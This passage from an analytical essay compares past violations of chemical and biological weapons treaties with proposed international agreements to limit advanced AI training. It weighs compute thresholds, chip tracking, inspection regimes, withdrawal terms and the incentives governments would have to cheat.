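It is better to judge the stakes by what people knew beforehand. By that standard, survival was clearly at stake for Ukraine in 2022 and for Syria's government in the worst years of its war, and arguably for Iraq while Iran was on the offensive and for South Africa's white government in the 1980s. Survival was not at stake in the other five of the nine cases: the Soviet Union in 1971, Libya in 2004, the United States in 2012 and both Russian cases. States therefore sometimes break equal rules even when their survival is not in danger.

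If high stakes drove the violations, each government's attacks should have become more common as danger grew, but neither Syria's use of chlorine nor Russia's use of tear gas consistently followed that pattern.

### What a denial is worth

Seven of the nine violations involved denial or secrecy, and some writers treat this as a sign that the rules are strong. Price and Tannenwald cite Iraq, which admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran. It then pleaded self-defence while still saying it supported the general ban. It did not claim that gas was humane, although Germany had called gas no crueller than guns in the First World War and an American senator had argued in the 1920s that it was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel.

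This is good evidence that what governments can say in public has changed, but poor evidence of what they believe, because a leader who only wants to avoid sanctions has as much reason to deny a violation as one who feels guilty about it. A denial does suggest that the government expects someone else to object, and therefore that C is greater than zero.

Governments also deny violations for reasons that have little to do with the rule. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its military capabilities secret, as it did with many legal weapons. Russia would have denied trying to murder Skripal even if its agents had used a gun. To attribute such denials to the rule, one would have to show that the government lied more, or took more trouble over the lie, because of the weapon involved.

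Some ordinary people also misstate their views on chemical weapons. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz 2021) used list experiments, which let people reveal an opinion without stating it openly. Typically, each person reports only how many statements on a list they agree with, and researchers add the sensitive statement to some people's lists and compare the averages. The paper found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misrepresent their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. Those respondents risked little more than embarrassment, while a government that admits to a chemical attack risks sanctions or air strikes.

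A government shows respect for a rule more convincingly by acting against its own interests than by denying a violation. It could investigate its own forces, let inspectors question the people involved or punish an officer who ordered an attack. Russia has denied every accusation against it, but it never opened a criminal investigation into Navalny's poisoning in 2020.

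## What the record implies for an agreement on advanced AI

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system may become. Researchers have drafted terms for one, borrowing from weapons treaties and especially from the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The researchers give more thought to detecting and stopping violations than to whether governments would find the rules fair.

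### A draft ban on superintelligence

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control such a system if it were built with present methods. The ban would last until researchers had solved that problem, which could take decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to it.

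Companies train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Every party would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would not. The parties would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because better methods would let a developer achieve more within the limit.

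These limits work only if inspectors know where the specialised chips are. Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and place it in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could still use the chips to run existing AI models.

Much of the procedure follows the CWC. A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, rather than the CWC's ten, and would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that the measure will work. That caution applies to challenge inspections, which no government has ever requested under the CWC.

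If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft would allow parties to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities in any country developing superintelligence, including one that had never joined. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. One of the precedents cited is the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It is discouraging because an attack that delays a programme can also end the inspections that show how far it has got, as happened in Iran.

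### Who would be bound equally

The draft's central ban would apply equally to every state. None could build superintelligence, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. This equality makes the draft more like the BWC and the CWC than the NPT.

Power to run the agreement would be very unequal. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, which could admit others later. The two would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto the technical staff. They could amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties. In any country, a training run between the two limits could start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had both approved it in writing. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, would follow the rules without being a party, as it already does with the NPT.

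Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies and keeps decisions quick. But it fits awkwardly with the challenge inspections that the draft takes from the CWC. A CWC inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the Council objects, whereas an inspection under the draft would need the whole Council's approval. The United States and China would each have something close to a Security Council veto, and could block inspections of their own territory. They would check each other mainly through their own intelligence agencies, and smaller states would have to trust the results.

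The draft would also preserve some existing advantages. Countries could keep using powerful models that their companies had trained before the agreement, while a country without one could not train its own. This resembles the NPT's cut-off date for nuclear tests, except that developers have published many of the older models for anyone to use. Parties could sell chip-making equipment to one another only if the Council agreed, so the United States or China could stop another member from building a chip industry. Developing countries already resent similar controls on chemicals and biological equipment.

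India could lawfully stay outside the NPT, but a state that rejected this agreement would lose access to AI chips and might be attacked. The drafters think they cannot let any state stay out, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. The agreement would therefore rely on pressure wherever states did not consent. The drafters do consider fairness when they propose lighter inspections for military data centres, and they admit that these might make the agreement less viable if others saw them as unfair. But their concern is whether governments would accept the agreement, and they do not rely on a sense of obligation to make members comply.

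### Checking what the chips are doing

Two other reports treat verification as the main problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a well-resourced government will try to cheat. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none are removed.

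Finding the chips does not reveal what they are computing. One remedy would be to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 could have fast links between its chips and slow links to the outside. It could still run models that answer users' questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run spread over many groups.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Inspectors would first check that declared work was what its owner claimed, and then look for undeclared work. Ideally each layer could expose a violation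 by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until engineers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they examined need years of development. Both teams are more hopeful about methods that rely on people or physical access. The weapons record gives this view some support, since insiders exposed several of the hidden programmes, but they did so years after the violations began. Violations of an AI agreement might need to be detected sooner.

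### Reputation and the right to leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar limit on training but assumes that no party can switch off another's chips. Material penalties would then do little to bind the great powers, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, though it is uncertain whether they would.

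The record of the weapons treaties suggests that concern for reputation is a weak foundation for an AI agreement. It may have helped keep the overdue American destruction programme going, but it did not stop Russia from using tear gas for a small advantage. Violating an AI agreement might also make reputation matter less just when the gain was greatest, because a country far ahead of all others would need their goodwill less.

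The two proposals differ sharply over how a government could leave:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Conditions on leaving | surrender or disable large groups of chips | extraordinary events |
| After leaving | still open to attack for developing superintelligence | not specified |

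Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If no outside country could develop advanced AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

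An easy exit would let a government legally start a race after a short wait. If exit were very hard, a government that changed its mind would lose its chips by giving honest notice, so it might prefer to cheat in secret. Finke recognises that parties are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The five states that left the landmine ban could do so openly partly because they lost so little by leaving.

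### How AI differs from germs and gas

The past violations are only a rough guide, because advanced AI differs from biological and chemical weapons in ways that affect the temptation to cheat and the chance of getting caught.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage from cheating | uncertain, and dependent on surprise | small against a prepared army | possibly decisive, if the owner can control it |
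| Civilian value | high for the science, none for the weapon | high for many ingredients, none for the weapon | high for the restricted systems themselves |
| Visibility of the work | very low | low for hidden stocks, higher for attacks | high for large data centres, low for research |
| Speed of change | faster with modern biotechnology | slow | very fast |

The difference in civilian value may matter most. A government can give up nerve gas and keep its chemical industry, but an AI model that a treaty forbids might also be a country's most valuable product. Scher and colleagues accept that their ban would give up benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. A government could therefore want to cheat even without a military purpose, and companies would have a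 strong interest in loosening the rules.

The hardware for advanced AI is easier to monitor than the materials for biological weapons. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they cover so much land and use so much power. One company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. The supply of germs has no such bottleneck. But an outsider who sees a data centre cannot tell whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Biopreparat hid weapons work inside a real drug industry, and a government could similarly hide forbidden training among ordinary computing.

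Research is even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. But they acknowledge that a handful of people with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

The rules would also have to change much faster than those for chemical weapons. The parties to the CWC first amended its lists of chemicals 22 years after it took effect. Under the draft AI agreement, the head of the technical staff could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

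### How efficiency weakens a limit on computing

Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training a model of a given ability takes about a third as many operations each year as the year before. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the requirement to about a seventh.

A fixed limit would therefore become weaker over time. At that rate, after five years developers could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would have needed about 240 times as many at the start. Finke acknowledges that a limit on computing alone would slow AI development without stopping it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban efficiency research to keep the limit from weakening, but enforcing that ban would depend on watching people, which is harder than counting chips.

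Their figures also make it possible to estimate how large a secret project would have to be. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days. The table extends that calculation to a 100-day run and adds their view of how easily governments could find a data centre of about that size.

| Operations | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 12,000 | probably good |
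| 10²⁵ | about 1,200 | unclear |
| 10²⁴ | about 120 | probably poor |

If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a project would move down one row roughly every two years. At that rate, a violation that governments could probably detect today might become very hard to detect in about four years.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added to this concern in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the state of the art. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's growing role in research to accelerate that progress.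 Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more computing power. The disclosure also does not directly defeat the draft ban, since a model can use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still exceed 10²⁴. But it shows that outsiders had overestimated how much computing an advanced model requires, and a treaty based on the same overestimate would lead inspectors to look for violations in the wrong places.

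In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses "loss", a measure that takes account of better algorithms. Developers usually train a model first on large amounts of text, and its loss at that stage measures how well it predicts the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that each company set limits based partly on loss and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, because it leaves out the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. To verify a treaty limit on loss, inspectors would also need access to the models themselves, which governments and companies guard more closely than their buildings.

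### Independent checks and the Manchester Compact

Outsiders are beginning to get some access of this kind. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and a rival government probably would not.

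In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job so that auditors can check what share of computing goes into making AI more capable. In its example, a slowdown would cut that share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen think a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

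On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement with independent checks. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and AI should serve the public good.

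The plan is at an early stage, and the announcement does not specify who would choose the experts, what they could inspect or what would happen to a developer that turned them away. Burnham asked companies to be open and offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law.

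As announced, the compact would have much weaker checks than the CWC. The experts would examine developers, but the announcement includes no way for one government to demand an inspection of another. These checks may catch a careless company, but they would not expose a state that was helping a company cheat.

### Higher stakes or a shared danger

The weapons record can support pessimism about an AI agreement. Governments have broken equal bans for modest gains, and superintelligence might offer far larger ones. Scher and colleagues think that an obedient superintelligence could give whoever controlled it unrivalled economic and military power. In the cheating inequality, the gain would then outweigh any sense of obligation and any ordinary penalty. A government might also cheat mainly because it feared that a rival was already doing so.

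This inference assumes that leaders expect to control what they build, to finish before other governments discover the project and stop it, and to keep their lead. If they doubt any of this, cheating becomes less attractive, and verification and penalties are more likely to deter it.

The danger of the technology itself can lead to the opposite inference. A hidden stock of sarin mainly threatens other people, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would also threaten the government that built it. Scher and colleagues call the race to build one "lose-lose" and regard the incentive to cheat as an illusion. If they are right, governments would comply out of self-interest, and the agreement would need little legitimacy to hold.

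Whether the danger cancels the gain depends on what leaders believe. Suppose they think that building superintelligence has a chance d of ending in catastrophe. Call the benefit of success B and the loss from catastrophe D. The expected gain is then

(1 − d) × B − d × D

If d, the chance of catastrophe, is 10 per cent, a figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, cheating looks worthwhile unless leaders consider catastrophe more than nine times as bad as success is good. Leaders who believe human extinction is possible would probably put the ratio well above nine. Leaders who put the chance of catastrophe near zero, or who trust their own scientists to avoid it, would still expect to gain from cheating.

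Official concern is growing in at least one country, the United Kingdom. The AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The optimistic inference would apply to the United States and China only if they shared that concern, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to stop.

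The optimistic inference also holds only if each side believes that the other is complying. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, a government that holds back faces the danger without any of the possible benefit. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. Shared danger therefore makes verification more useful, because a government that wants to comply needs proof that others are complying too.

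The Cold War gives mixed evidence. Fear of nuclear war helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit some weapons and accept some inspections. However, neither gave up its nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet leaders who signed a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences were expanding their biological weapons programme at the time.

The shared danger may also deter a government least when it first considers cheating. Nobody knows how much training would produce an uncontrollable system, and a training run slightly above the limit would probably produce a useful model without causing a catastrophe. A government could fear superintelligence and still break the rules in small steps that each seemed safe.
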